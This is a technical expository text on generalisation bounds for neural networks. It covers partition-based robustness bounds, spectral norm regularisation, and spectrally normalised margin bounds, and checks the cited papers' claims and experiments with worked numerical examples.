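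Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies an activation. Suppose the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights add up to at most α, and the activation has Lipschitz constant 1, as ReLU and tanh do. If no input to the layer changes by more than t, the sum at each unit changes by at most αt, and so does the unit's output. After d layers, a change of up to γ in every input coordinate changes the network's output by at most αᵈγ. With α = 2 and γ = 0.1, this bound is 0.4 for two layers and about 102 for ten.

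The loss in this example is the absolute difference between the target and the output. Two examples in the same cell may also differ by up to γ in their targets, so their losses differ by at most (1 + αᵈ)γ. Xu and Mannor's proof gives this value for ε, but the example as printed omits the 1. If all the weights are zero, the output is constant and the printed formula gives ε = 0, but two examples with targets γ apart can have losses γ apart. In classification we can give each label its own cells, so the target does not vary within a cell and ε = αᵈγ.

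The number of hidden units does not appear in ε. Xu and Mannor note that this agrees with Bartlett's earlier result that the size of a network's weights matters more than the number of its units. But width can still affect ε through α, which is a sum over incoming weights. A unit with 1,000 incoming weights of size 0.03 has a sum of 30. Widening a layer leaves ε unchanged only if the individual weights shrink in proportion.

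Depth has a stronger effect, because ε grows exponentially with the number of layers whenever α exceeds 1. An α below 1 avoids this growth but leaves the network nearly constant. With α = 0.9 and ten layers, the output varies by at most 0.35 over all inputs between 0 and 1. If half the labels are +1 and half are −1, the average training loss is then at least 0.82.

The formula is also looser than the proof requires, because it uses the largest sum in the network for every layer. If three layers have sums of 1, 1 and 8, α³ is 512, but the product of the three sums is only 8.

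### The number of inputs

The table gives the partition bound on the generalisation gap for networks restricted to α = 2 during training. The labels are +1 and −1, and a final tanh keeps the output between them, so the loss is at most 2. There are 60,000 training examples, the inputs lie between 0 and 1, δ is 0.05, and the cell width minimises the bound.

| Input coordinates | Two layers | Four layers | Six layers |
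|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 1.87 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.86 | 4.26 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 2.87 | 7.22 |

An output with the wrong sign is at least 1 away from the label, so the expected loss is an upper bound on the error rate. The error rate can't exceed 1, so a gap bound above 1 doesn't limit it. The partition bound is informative for shallow networks with up to three inputs, and for six-layer networks only if they have a single input.

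Image classifiers have far more inputs. With 60,000 images of 784 pixels, a loss of at most 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is below 1 only when the number of cells, K, is below about 43,000, even if ε is zero. Splitting each pixel's range in half, the coarsest way to divide every pixel, gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. With ten labels, staying below 43,000 cells means splitting at most 12 of the 784 pixels, which gives 40,960 cells. The sharper constant from the large-margin section halves the square-root term, which raises the limit to about 173,000 cells and the number of pixels to 14.

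Such coarse cells also make ε large. If a cell covers the full range of a pixel, its width is 1 and ε is αᵈ. Than and colleagues cite an estimate of order 10⁴⁰ for the corresponding constant of VGG-19, an image classifier with 19 layers. With that constant, ε is below 1 only if the cells are narrower than about 10⁻⁴⁰.

### Counting only the occupied cells

Most of the 2⁷⁸⁴ cells contain no training image. Kawaguchi and colleagues use this to replace √K in the bound. Let T be the number of cells that contain at least one training example, and let ζ be the trained model's largest loss. With probability at least 1 − δ,

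expected loss ≤ training loss + ε + ζ(2.41√(T ln(2K/δ)/n) + 2T ln(2K/δ)/n).

The proof must again limit the error from misestimating the cell probabilities. Let cell i have probability pᵢ and contain a fraction qᵢ of the n training examples. Xu and Mannor consider all 2ᴷ unions of cells, which puts K itself under the square root. Kawaguchi and colleagues consider each cell separately. Since qᵢ typically differs from pᵢ by about √(pᵢ/n), rare cells have small errors. Making the bound hold for all K cells at once, for both overestimates and underestimates, means dividing δ by 2K, which adds only ln(2K) under the root.

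For the occupied cells, these errors add up to a total proportional to the sum of √pᵢ, which is at most √T. The proof limits the probability of the empty cells as a total, because there may be an enormous number of them and separate limits would bring back a term of order √K. Every training example is in an occupied cell, so the fractions qᵢ of those cells add up to 1. The total probability of the empty cells is therefore exactly the amount by which the qᵢ overstate the total probability of the occupied cells, which the proof has already limited in terms of T.

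Suppose there are a million cells but all 60,000 examples fall into only 20 of them. With δ = 0.05 and losses up to 1, the old square-root term is 4.8 and the new term is 0.20.

This improvement is consistent with the lower bound mentioned in the large-margin section. Qian and colleagues showed that the total error Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ| grows as √K for some distributions, including the one that makes all cells equally likely. Their result rules out a much smaller limit that depends only on K and n and holds for every distribution, but the new limit also depends on T, the number of occupied cells. When all cells are equally likely, nearly all of them are occupied. With 1,000 such cells and 60,000 examples, the total error is about 0.10 on average, T is 1,000, and the new term is 1.37, while the old one is 0.15. The new term is therefore better for concentrated data and worse for evenly spread data. An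 analyst can give each bound half of δ and use whichever is smaller.

T stays small if a few cells hold most of the probability. Kawaguchi and colleagues prove that if the cell probabilities, sorted in decreasing order, fall off exponentially, T grows only with a power of ln n and does not depend on K. For example, if each cell is about 10% less likely than the one before it, then with 95% probability 60,000 examples occupy at most about 115 cells. With a million cells in total, the new term is about 0.51.

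For images, ln K still depends on the number of pixels. With each pixel's range split in half and ten labels, ln(2K/δ) is about 549. If every label occurs in the training set, at least ten cells are occupied. With exactly ten, the new term is 0.91, compared with about 10¹¹⁶ for the old one, but with twelve it is 1.02, which is vacuous. Splitting each pixel's range in half in effect turns every image into pure black and white, so having only ten occupied cells would require all training images of a given digit to become identical. Handwritten digits vary far more than that. If each of the 60,000 images had its own cell, the new term would be about 1,155.

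### How many cells real data occupy

Kawaguchi and colleagues counted occupied cells for seven image data sets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for synthetic data with 1,000 training points. They used three kinds of partition:

- a grid that divides each input coordinate into ten intervals;
- a similar grid applied after a random projection of each input to three numbers;
- clusters around unlabelled images, where each cell contains the inputs closest to one of those images.

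The experiments compare K with T, but not the values of the two bounds. In the original input space, T was far smaller than K for every data set. This is inevitable for image data, because T cannot exceed the number of training examples, while a grid with ten intervals per pixel has 10⁷⁸⁴ cells for MNIST. The bound is informative only if T ln(2K/δ) is below about a tenth of n. With this grid and ten labels, the new term for 60,000 images is at least 1.93, however concentrated the images are.

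For the random projection, Kawaguchi and colleagues report fewer than 30 occupied cells out of 100, with about 60,000 training examples. At δ = 0.05 the old term is 0.049, and the new term is smaller only if at most two cells are occupied. With 29 occupied cells, the new term is 0.16. The appendix instead describes a grid of 1,000 cells, with ten intervals in each of three dimensions. For that grid, the new term is smaller with up to 20 occupied cells. The paper concludes that the new bounds are significantly tighter for all three partitions, but a low ratio of T to K does not establish this.

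The projection also makes ε hard to control. Each of the three numbers is an average of all the pixels with random positive weights, so for a large image all three are close to its overall brightness. This explains why so few cells are occupied, but it also means that images of similar brightness share a cell even if they show different things. Under the 0–1 loss, ε is 1 unless the classifier treats all images in a cell with the same label alike. Kawaguchi and colleagues leave ε out of the comparison because it is the same in both bounds, but whether either bound is useful depends on its size.

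When the partition used clusters, most data sets had 5,000 labelled images, and the remaining training images served as cluster centres. For MNIST this gives 55,000 cells, so at least 50,000 of them must be empty. The new term is below 1 only if the 5,000 labelled images occupy at most 36 cells, an average of about 140 or more per cell.

Kawaguchi and colleagues also compare their bound with uniform stability, for least-squares regression with a penalty λw², a single input between 0 and 1, and targets between 0 and B. They argue that the partition bound is far better when B is large, as it is when the data contain large outliers. But they take the squared loss to be at most √(B/λ), which is wrong because the prediction at input 0 is 0 for every w, so an example there with target B has loss B². With B = 10 and λ = 1, that loss is 100, while √(B/λ) is about 3.2.

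With the corrected value, 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the stability bound on the gap is about 4.5. If ten of 1,000 cells are occupied, the new partition term is about 10.5, even without ε. Both bounds grow as B², so outliers do not change which is smaller. The partition bound can still be better when λ is small, because the stability bound grows as 1/λ.

### Replacing the worst cell with an average

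The work on occupied cells leaves ε unchanged, and ε depends on the worst cell that contains a training example. One region where a network's output changes steeply is enough to make ε large. Than and colleagues use a weighted average instead, so each cell needs only a local Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the loss changes inside that cell. If 99% of the training examples are in cells with a constant of 2 and the rest are in cells with a constant of 1,000, the weighted average is about 12.

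Than and colleagues present three bounds, each at least as tight as the one before. All three include a term for misestimated cell probabilities, and they differ in what they measure in each cell:

- the largest difference between the loss on a training example and the loss on any other point in the cell, added to the training loss;
- the average difference between the loss on a training example and the loss on a new example, added to the training loss;
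- the average loss on new examples, without the training loss.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 20% of the training examples and 20% of the new examples in every cell. The largest difference between two losses in a cell is 1, so the first bound is at least 1.2. A random training example and a random new one from the same cell have different losses 32% of the time, so the second bound is at least 0.52. The third bound starts from 0.20, the true error rate.

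The proof of the earlier bounds holds for all models at once, so we can calculate ε for the one model that training returned, even when training is randomised, as in stochastic gradient descent. This answers another argument by Than and colleagues, that the earlier bounds are hard to apply to such training because ε must cover every model it might return. Their own bounds also need only the model at hand.

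#### Results on ImageNet

Than and colleagues calculated the bounds for 20 publicly available image classifiers trained on the 1,281,167 images of ImageNet. They randomly chose 10,000 of the 50,000 validation images and assigned each training image to the closest one. They used the validation set to estimate the losses within cells. The table shows four of the classifiers, with δ = 0.01 and the 0–1 loss. The second column is one minus the accuracy that the classifiers' publisher reports, and the third is the bound with the worst cell's ε.

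| Classifier | Reported error | Worst cell | Largest differences | Average differences | Average losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 V1 | 0.302 | 1.527 | 1.527 | 0.917 | 0.625 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.229 | 1.400 | 1.398 | 0.681 | 0.518 |
| ResNet152 V2 | 0.177 | 1.337 | 1.333 | 0.552 | 0.468 |
| SwinTransformer B V2 | 0.159 | 1.345 | 1.342 | 0.551 | 0.444 |

The last two bounds are below 1 for all 20 classifiers. The first new bound, which uses the largest difference in each cell, hardly improves on the old one. A cell contains about 128 training images on average, so almost every cell has both right and wrong predictions, which makes its largest difference 1.

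The bounds also rank the classifiers well. The correlation with accuracy is −0.993 for the bound with average losses and −0.967 for the one with the worst cell's ε. The second bound is vacuous, so a strong correlation does not show that a bound is informative.

The figures below 1 are also doubtful as guarantees, because the theorem depends on the true average loss on new examples in each cell, which is unknown. Than and colleagues estimate this loss from the validation images, and they acknowledge that the bounds are non-vacuous only in an empirical sense. The weighted average of the estimates over all the cells is very close to the validation error. For ResNet18, the average is 0.310 and the reported error is 0.302.

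An analyst with 50,000 validation images can get a tighter bound without using cells. By Hoeffding's inequality, the expected error is at most the validation error plus 0.007, with 99% confidence. For ResNet18 this gives about 0.31, compared with 0.625 from the partition bound. The new bound assumes that nobody used the validation images to train or select the classifier.

About half of the 0.625 for ResNet18 comes from the term for misestimated cell probabilities. Than and colleagues use Kawaguchi and colleagues' refined version of this term, which gives less weight to cells with low average loss and is between about 0.28 and 0.32 for the 20 classifiers. Xu and Mannor's original term is 0.10 here, because 10,000 cells are few compared with 1.28 million images. Using the original term with the same estimates would lower the ResNet18 figure to about 0.41. The bound with the worst cell's ε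 would still be vacuous, at about 1.32.

Averaging the largest differences helps more when the loss takes many values. Than and colleagues also tested principal component analysis, which summarises each input by its components along a few directions. The loss is minus the sum of the squared components, so it is never positive, and any positive bound is vacuous. With 100 components on CIFAR-10, the validation loss was −864. Without the term for misestimated cell probabilities, the old bound was 2,127, and the new bound with the largest differences was −616.

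### Whether the old bounds fail for the best possible classifier

Than and colleagues claim that, when classes overlap, the older bounds are vacuous for the Bayes classifier under every partition. The large-margin section gave a counterexample, and the definitions and the proof of their theorem show where the argument fails.

The first problem is the definition of overlap. Than and colleagues define the margin of an example under a classifier as the largest distance within which the classifier predicts the example's label everywhere. An example is in the overlapping area if its margin is zero under every classifier. But a classifier that always predicts +1 gives every example with label +1 an unlimited margin, and one that always predicts −1 does the same for examples with label −1. The overlapping area is therefore empty. The theorem assumes it has positive probability, so as written the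 theorem never applies.

The overlapping area is presumably meant to be the set of inputs that can occur with either label. With that definition, the first step of the proof works. If one cell contains the whole overlapping area, it contains the same input with both labels. The classifier is right about one and wrong about the other, so ε = 1. The proof then divides the area into finitely many cells and repeats the argument for one of them, which assumes that this cell contains both labels. But the cells divide the space of labelled examples, so a cell may contain only one label, as the cells for large-margin classifiers do.

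In the earlier example, an input x between 0 and 1 has label +1 with probability x, and the Bayes classifier has an error rate of 0.25. Splitting the inputs at the classifier's decision boundary, 0.5, and giving each label its own cells produces four cells. The classifier is always right or always wrong within each cell, so ε = 0. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the old bound on the expected error is the training error plus 0.034, or about 0.28. The bound converges to 0.25 as n grows.

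This partition requires knowing the best boundary in advance, which is a possible objection to it. But Than and colleagues also use a cell that an analyst would not know, the overlapping area, when they show that their own bounds converge for the Bayes classifier.

Majority voting avoids the problem without knowing the boundary, because its predictions are always constant within each cell. With 25 equal intervals and separate cells for each label, ε is 0 and the second term is about 0.09. The best labelling of the 25 intervals has an error rate of 0.2504, almost as low as the Bayes classifier's. As the data grow, the analyst can use more intervals, and both the second term and the excess error go to zero.

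The Bayes classifier differs from this labelling only on half of the middle interval, or 2% of the inputs. But its boundary at 0.5 runs through that interval, so with the same cells it has ε = 1 if any training example falls there. This part of the objection therefore still holds. Under the 0–1 loss, the main partition bound is vacuous if the decision boundary crosses even one occupied cell, however accurate the classifier is, and a network's learned boundary will almost always cross some.

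## Spectrally regularised networks: what smaller layer norms do for expected loss

The partition bound is vacuous for image classifiers because the pixels create too many cells. Another family of bounds depends on the network instead of the input space, mainly through the product of the layers' spectral norms. This product also limits the network's Lipschitz constant. Training can reduce the product directly, but this does not always tighten the bound, and a tighter bound does not necessarily mean fewer errors on new data.

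### Penalising the norm or fixing it

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, train a network with L layers to minimise

average training loss + (λ/2)(‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_L‖²),

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the spectral norm of layer i's weight matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Their reasoning is that training on disturbed examples makes a network insensitive only near its training inputs, whereas limiting the layer norms makes it less sensitive everywhere, including at inputs it has never received.

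Computing a spectral norm exactly at every training step would be slow, so the paper uses power iteration. This method starts with a random vector v, computes u = Wv, then replaces v with Wᵀu, where Wᵀ is the transpose of W. Each round turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most, and the length of the new v divided by the length of u approaches the spectral norm. The paper mistakenly prints the inverse of this ratio. For a matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5, starting from (1, 1), the estimate is 2.96 after one round and 3.00 after two. One round per training step was enough in the experiments, because each step can start from the previous step's v.

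The 3 and the 0.5 are the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. The spectral penalty shrinks only the largest, while weight decay, the usual penalty on the sum of the squared weights, shrinks all of them in proportion. Yoshida and Miyato argue that shrinking them all can discard information about the input that the network needs.

*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) fixes each layer's norm instead of penalising it. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains an image generator against a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. At every training step, the method divides each of the discriminator's weight matrices by its spectral norm. A matrix with singular values of 3 and 0.5, for example, ends up with 1 and 0.17, and the product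 of the layers' norms is 1. With a penalty, the norm settles wherever the training loss and the penalty balance. Miyato and colleagues aimed to stabilise training and improve the images, so their experiments do not measure a classifier's error on new data.

### Why a convolution's norm differs from its kernel's

Most image networks use convolutional layers, which apply one small set of weights, the kernel, to every patch of the image. Both papers arrange the kernel as a matrix, with one row for each output channel and one column for each weight applied to a patch, and take the spectral norm of that matrix. This norm describes the layer's effect on a single patch. The norm of the whole layer can be larger, because patches overlap and the layer uses each input value several times.

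A one-dimensional kernel with weights (1, 1, 1), written as a matrix with one row, has norm √3, or about 1.73. But a layer that applies this kernel at every position turns a long constant signal into one three times as large, so the layer's norm is close to 3. If the kernel moved three places at a time, the patches would not overlap and the layer's norm would be √3.

With a 3 × 3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time, each pixel belongs to at most nine patches, so the layer's norm lies between the reshaped kernel's norm and three times that. For ten such layers, each with a reshaped norm of 1, the product of the layer norms could be as large as 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Miyato and colleagues mention in a footnote that the norm depends on how far the kernel moves and how the image is padded, and treat the difference as a fixed factor. This factor matters little for stabilising training, but it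 matters for a guarantee because it multiplies from layer to layer.

Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2020), in *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs*, say that stricter implementations of spectral normalisation perform poorly without retuning. They attribute the popular version's success to the way it keeps gradients, the slopes that training follows, from exploding or vanishing. This can help optimisation whether or not the generalisation gap changes.

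### The 2017 experiments

Yoshida and Miyato compared four ways of training image classifiers: no regularisation, weight decay with a coefficient of 0.0001, adversarial training, and the spectral penalty with λ = 0.01. They used batches of 64 or 4,096 images per training step, because networks trained with large batches tend to generalise worse. The table gives test accuracy in per cent and omits adversarial training, which never did best.

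| Network and data | Batch size | No regularisation | Weight decay | Spectral penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 90.4 |
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 85.8 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 62.6 | 67.2 | 66.9 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 59.7 | 61.8 | 64.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 67.5 | 71.8 | 70.9 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 63.9 | 67.1 | 69.7 |
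| DenseNet, STL-10 | 64 | 72.4 | 72.3 | 73.5 |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 4,096 | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.7 |

The spectral penalty had the highest accuracy in six of the eight settings. Its average lead over weight decay was 2.0 percentage points with large batches but only 0.2 with small ones. Weight decay with small batches gave the best overall result for both networks on CIFAR-100.

A CIFAR test set has 10,000 images, so an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about half a point from sampling alone. The paper gives one figure per setting and doesn't report the spread over repeated runs. It also uses the same weight-decay coefficient throughout, and tuning it for each network might have reduced the difference. The large-batch results on CIFAR are too big to be sampling error, but the small-batch results show no clear advantage over weight decay.

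For DenseNet on CIFAR-100 with small batches, Yoshida and Miyato report a generalisation gap of 0.080 with weight decay and 0.095 with the spectral penalty. This contradicts their statement that the spectral penalty gave the smallest gap everywhere except on STL-10. Each gap is the smallest difference between training and test accuracy at any point in training where test accuracy exceeded a chosen threshold, not the difference for the final network.

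To explain the results, they measured how steeply the loss changes as an input moves. The slope on test images grew during training along with the generalisation gap, but the slope on training images did not predict the gap well. They conclude that generalisation depends on the loss being insensitive to changes around test inputs.

However, the slope of the loss also depends on how often the network is wrong. The loss here is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. Its slope is near zero where the network is confidently right, however steep the scores are, and can be large where the network is confidently wrong. So a network that makes more mistakes on test images tends to have a larger loss slope on those images, even if its scores are no more sensitive.

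### Two bounds built from layer norms

In a network with several classes, the score margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The spectral bounds limit the error rate on new data to the fraction of training examples with a score margin of at most γ, plus a complexity term. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every network and every γ at once, the complexity term is at most of order

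‖X‖ R ln(h)/(γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n), where R = (∏ ρᵢ‖Wᵢ‖) × (Σ (aᵢ/‖Wᵢ‖)^(2/3))^(3/2).

The quantities are as follows:

- n is the number of training examples, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. If no input is longer than B, ‖X‖ is at most B√n, so for a fixed R and γ the first term shrinks as 1/√n.
- ρᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of the activation in layer i, which is 1 for ReLU. The first factor of R is therefore the familiar product of layer norms.
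- aᵢ measures how far layer i is from a reference matrix fixed in advance, often zero. It adds up, over the units in the layer, the Euclidean length of the difference in incoming weights.
- h is the largest number of units in any layer, counting the input coordinates as a layer.

The proof uses a finite set of outputs to approximate all those that networks within given norm limits can produce on the training inputs. For one layer, it writes the weight matrix as a weighted average of simple matrices, each with a single nonzero entry. An average of k of these, drawn at random, approximates the layer's outputs with an error that shrinks as 1/√k. A layer with d inputs and m units has at most (2dm)ᵏ such averages, so the logarithm of the covering number is at most about k ln(2dm).

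The proof then combines the layers. The spectral norms of the later layers multiply any approximation error in an earlier layer, which is why the product of spectral norms appears in the bound. Standard results convert the covering number into a limit on how well the networks could fit random signs, and then into a limit on the gap.

The bound avoids counting cells of the input space because only the logarithm of a covering number is under its square root, and the layer norms largely determine that logarithm. The number of pixels appears in ln(h) and can affect the lengths of the inputs.

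Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reach a similar result by a different route. Their complexity term is of order

√((B²L²h ln(Lh) × ∏‖Wᵢ‖² × Σ(‖Wᵢ‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖²) + ln(Ln/δ))/(γ²n)),

where ‖Wᵢ‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

The proof starts from a PAC-Bayes theorem, which bounds the error of a network with random noise added to its weights. The analyst fixes a prior distribution over the weights before seeing the data. The bound grows with the divergence between this prior and the distribution of the noisy trained weights. If both are Gaussian with standard deviation s, and the prior is centred on zero, the divergence is the sum of the squared trained weights divided by 2s². More noise therefore gives a smaller bound.

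The noise must not change the predictions, though. If it moves each score by less than γ/4, an example with a score margin of γ keeps a margin of at least γ/2. Neyshabur and colleagues show that noise matrices Uᵢ change the output by at most

eB × ∏‖Wᵢ‖ × Σ(‖Uᵢ‖/‖Wᵢ‖), with e ≈ 2.718,

provided that no ‖Uᵢ‖ exceeds ‖Wᵢ‖/L. A network with a large norm product tolerates little noise, so s must be small and the divergence is large. Substituting the largest permitted s gives the bound. Since that s depends on the trained weights, while the prior may not, the proof repeats the argument for a grid of values.

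According to both papers, the final version of the bound by Bartlett and colleagues is at least as good, up to logarithms. It is still vacuous for ordinary networks. Suppose a network has four layers whose 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrices preserve lengths exactly, followed by an output layer with ten perpendicular rows of length 1, one for each class. All the spectral norms are 1, and with zero reference matrices R is about 8,140. For inputs of length 1, the score margin cannot exceed about 1.05. With 60,000 examples, the bound's first term is then at least 31, even without its constants and logarithms. Reducing it to 1 would take about 60 million examples.

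Counting parameters gives a slightly better bound here, of order Lh/√n, or about 20. Neyshabur and colleagues note that their bound improves on parameter counting only if the Frobenius norm of each layer is well below √(h/L) times its spectral norm, which happens when a few singular values dominate. The spectral penalty works against this, since Yoshida and Miyato found that it made the singular values of a typical layer nearly equal, while the other methods left a few much larger than the rest.

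The penalty can still lower the bound in a deep network. Suppose five layers of width 1,000 each have one singular value of 3 and 999 of 0.5, and the penalty reduces each 3 to 0.5. The product of the spectral norms falls by a factor of 6⁵, or 7,776. The other factor in the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues rises by a factor of 5.9, which offsets about one layer's sixfold reduction. The bound therefore falls by a factor of about 1,300 if the margins stay the same, but they usually will not.

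### What happens when the weights shrink

As with the linear classifier in the first section, halving the weights in one layer of a ReLU network without offsets halves every score and changes no predicted label. Suppose three layers have spectral norms of 2, 3 and 1.5, so that their product is 9, and a typical score margin is 1.8. Halving the middle layer's weights reduces the product to 4.5 and the margin to 0.9, so the ratio of product to margin is still 5. With zero reference matrices, aᵢ/‖Wᵢ‖ does not change either, so the bound at half the old threshold equals the old bound.

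If a bound depended only on the margin, scaling up the weights could make the bound arbitrarily small without changing any predictions. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) therefore calls it critical to normalise the margins by the weights.

The spectral penalty can therefore fall without improving the bound. Two layers with norms of 4 and 1 have a sum of squares of 17. Rescaling both to 2 reduces the sum to 8 and leaves the network's output unchanged. Shrinking all the layers together lowers the penalty further but only makes the predictions less confident. The bound improves only if the product of the norms falls faster than the margins. In the three-layer example, a product of 3 lowers the ratio from 5 to 3.3 if the margin is 0.9, but raises it to 6 if the margin is 0.5.

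The same argument applies to spectral normalisation. Dividing each matrix of a trained network by its norm reduces the product of the norms to 1 and the margin to 0.2, so the ratio of product to margin is still 5. Normalisation can tighten the bound only if training under the norm constraint finds a different function.

Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input to a standard mean and variance. Halving the weights before this operation halves the product of the weight norms, but it doesn't change the scores or the network's sensitivity to its input, because the rescaling factor doubles to compensate. The standard DenseNet design includes batch normalisation, so any benefit of the spectral penalty for DenseNet must have come from the relative sizes of the singular values or from the course of training, not from smaller weights as such.

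Bartlett and colleagues tested whether weight decay improves the ratio in practice. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several strengths of weight decay and found no visible improvement in the normalised margins. They leave open how to design a penalty that does improve them.

### True and random labels

Even a vacuous bound might explain something if it were larger for networks that generalise worse. Bartlett and colleagues tested this by training AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with random ones. They used plain stochastic gradient descent without regularisation. The network can fit both training sets perfectly, but random labels contain no information that would help it classify new images.

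The raw score margins at the end of training were similar for true and random labels. After division by R‖X‖/n, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller, so the bound was larger where the gap between test and training error was larger. During training, the product of the layer norms grew with this gap but kept growing after the gap levelled off. Dividing the product by the margin removed this later growth.

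The comparison shows that the normalised margin reflects a difference that the raw margin does not. But it compares two extremes, and a measure that separates them may not rank two reasonable networks correctly. In the same experiments, the normalised margins for CIFAR-100 looked about as bad as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. Yet networks can learn CIFAR-100. Yoshida and Miyato's unregularised networks, which had different designs, classified 60% to 68% of its test images correctly.

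### Rankings across thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran a broader test in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They chose three values for each of seven training settings and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations, stopping each at the same training loss. For each of more than 40 measures, they compared the networks' ranking by that measure with their ranking by generalisation gap, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the two orders agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

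The table shows the correlations when only one setting varies and across all the networks together. The spectral measure follows the bound of Bartlett and colleagues. The path norm combines the products of the weights along every route from input to output. Sharpness measures how small a change in the weights, relative to their size, can raise the training error.

| Setting varied | Spectral measure | Path norm | Sharpness |
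|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | −0.26 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Dropout | −0.76 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate | −0.67 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Depth | −0.91 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Optimiser | −0.13 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Weight decay | −0.07 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Width | −0.24 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| All networks | −0.54 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

The spectral measure's correlation with the generalisation gap has the wrong sign in every row. Over all the networks, the measure ranks about 77% of pairs of networks in the wrong order. Much of this comes from depth, because the deeper networks in the study had smaller gaps, but each extra layer adds a factor to the product. The correlation is close to zero for weight decay, the setting most like a penalty on norms.

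These results do not refute the theorem, because an upper bound can hold for every network and still rank them badly. Jiang and colleagues changed the norms only indirectly, through other settings that also affected the gap. More dropout, for example, reduced the gap but increased the norms. They considered adding each measure to the training loss as a penalty, but decided that the results would be hard to interpret because the penalty might make training harder or only duplicate an existing bias of gradient descent.

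In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) object to averaging a measure's results across settings, because the average can conceal a setting in which the measure always fails. They argue that a theory should hold throughout the range it claims to cover. They compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting, using CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a data set of house numbers), and discarded pairs whose generalisation gaps differed by less than the measurement noise. This left 328 of the 4,000 comparisons between networks of different widths.

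Each of the 24 measures predicted the wrong direction for every random seed in at least one comparison. Judging measures by their worst case is a severe standard, since one bad comparison among thousands is enough to fail. The average results are more informative about spectral norms, and the spectral measures also did poorly on average. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, and norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed.

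The support vector machine (SVM) shows why a norm can appear in a good bound without causing the low error. Among the classifiers that give every training example a score margin of at least 1, the SVM chooses the one with the smallest weights, and their norm appears in a bound on its error rate. This norm is a result of the data and the training rule. Multiplying the trained weights by ten increases it but changes no prediction, so the error rate stays the same.

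### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that both spectral bounds grew with more training data, although a bound should shrink along with the error. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, one image at a time, until 99% of the training images had a score margin of at least 10. With n training images, the test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), while the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n and the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore cut the error by a factor of about 2.7 and raised the bounds by a factor of at least about 4.8. The bounds still grew when the margin threshold was raised, but their dependence on n improved with larger batches.

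Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, the requirement that a bound hold for every classifier in some set at once. They study two-sided bounds, which limit how far expected loss can be above or below training loss. They construct cases, including a linear classifier and a wide ReLU network, in which the error on new data is at most some small ε but every two-sided uniform convergence bound is at least about 1 − ε. This holds even if the set contains only low-error classifiers that training actually produces.

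A toy example shows how this can happen. Inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and every label is +1. The learner returns a classifier that answers +1 everywhere except at n points, each half a unit from one of the n training inputs, with 0 and 1 treated as the same point. This classifier has no training errors and an expected loss of 0. Shifting every training input by half a unit gives another equally likely training set, and the classifier trained on that set is wrong on every example in the original one. A two-sided uniform bound must cover that classifier on the original set, where its average loss is 1 and its expected loss is 0. The bound must therefore be at least 1, even though every classifier the learner returns has an expected loss of 0.

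One reply is that the second classifier does better on new data than on the original training set, so a one-sided bound on expected loss would still hold. Nagarajan and Kolter answer that PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually one-sided, also become nearly vacuous in their examples. Another reply is to bound the loss of a simpler substitute. In the toy example, the classifier that always answers +1 agrees with the learned one except at isolated points, so a bound for it also applies to the learned one. For a real network, someone would have to find such a substitute and show that it agrees with the original on nearly all new inputs. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that existing bounds for compressed networks apply only to the compressed version.

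They state that their result concerns gradient descent without explicit regularisation, and nothing limited the norms in their experiments. They do not rule out that uniform convergence works with a penalty such as weight decay, and this is the most relevant limit on their result for spectral regularisation. If a penalty or normalisation kept R from growing with n while the margins stayed the same, the complexity term would shrink as 1/√n.

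### Measures that change when the error does not

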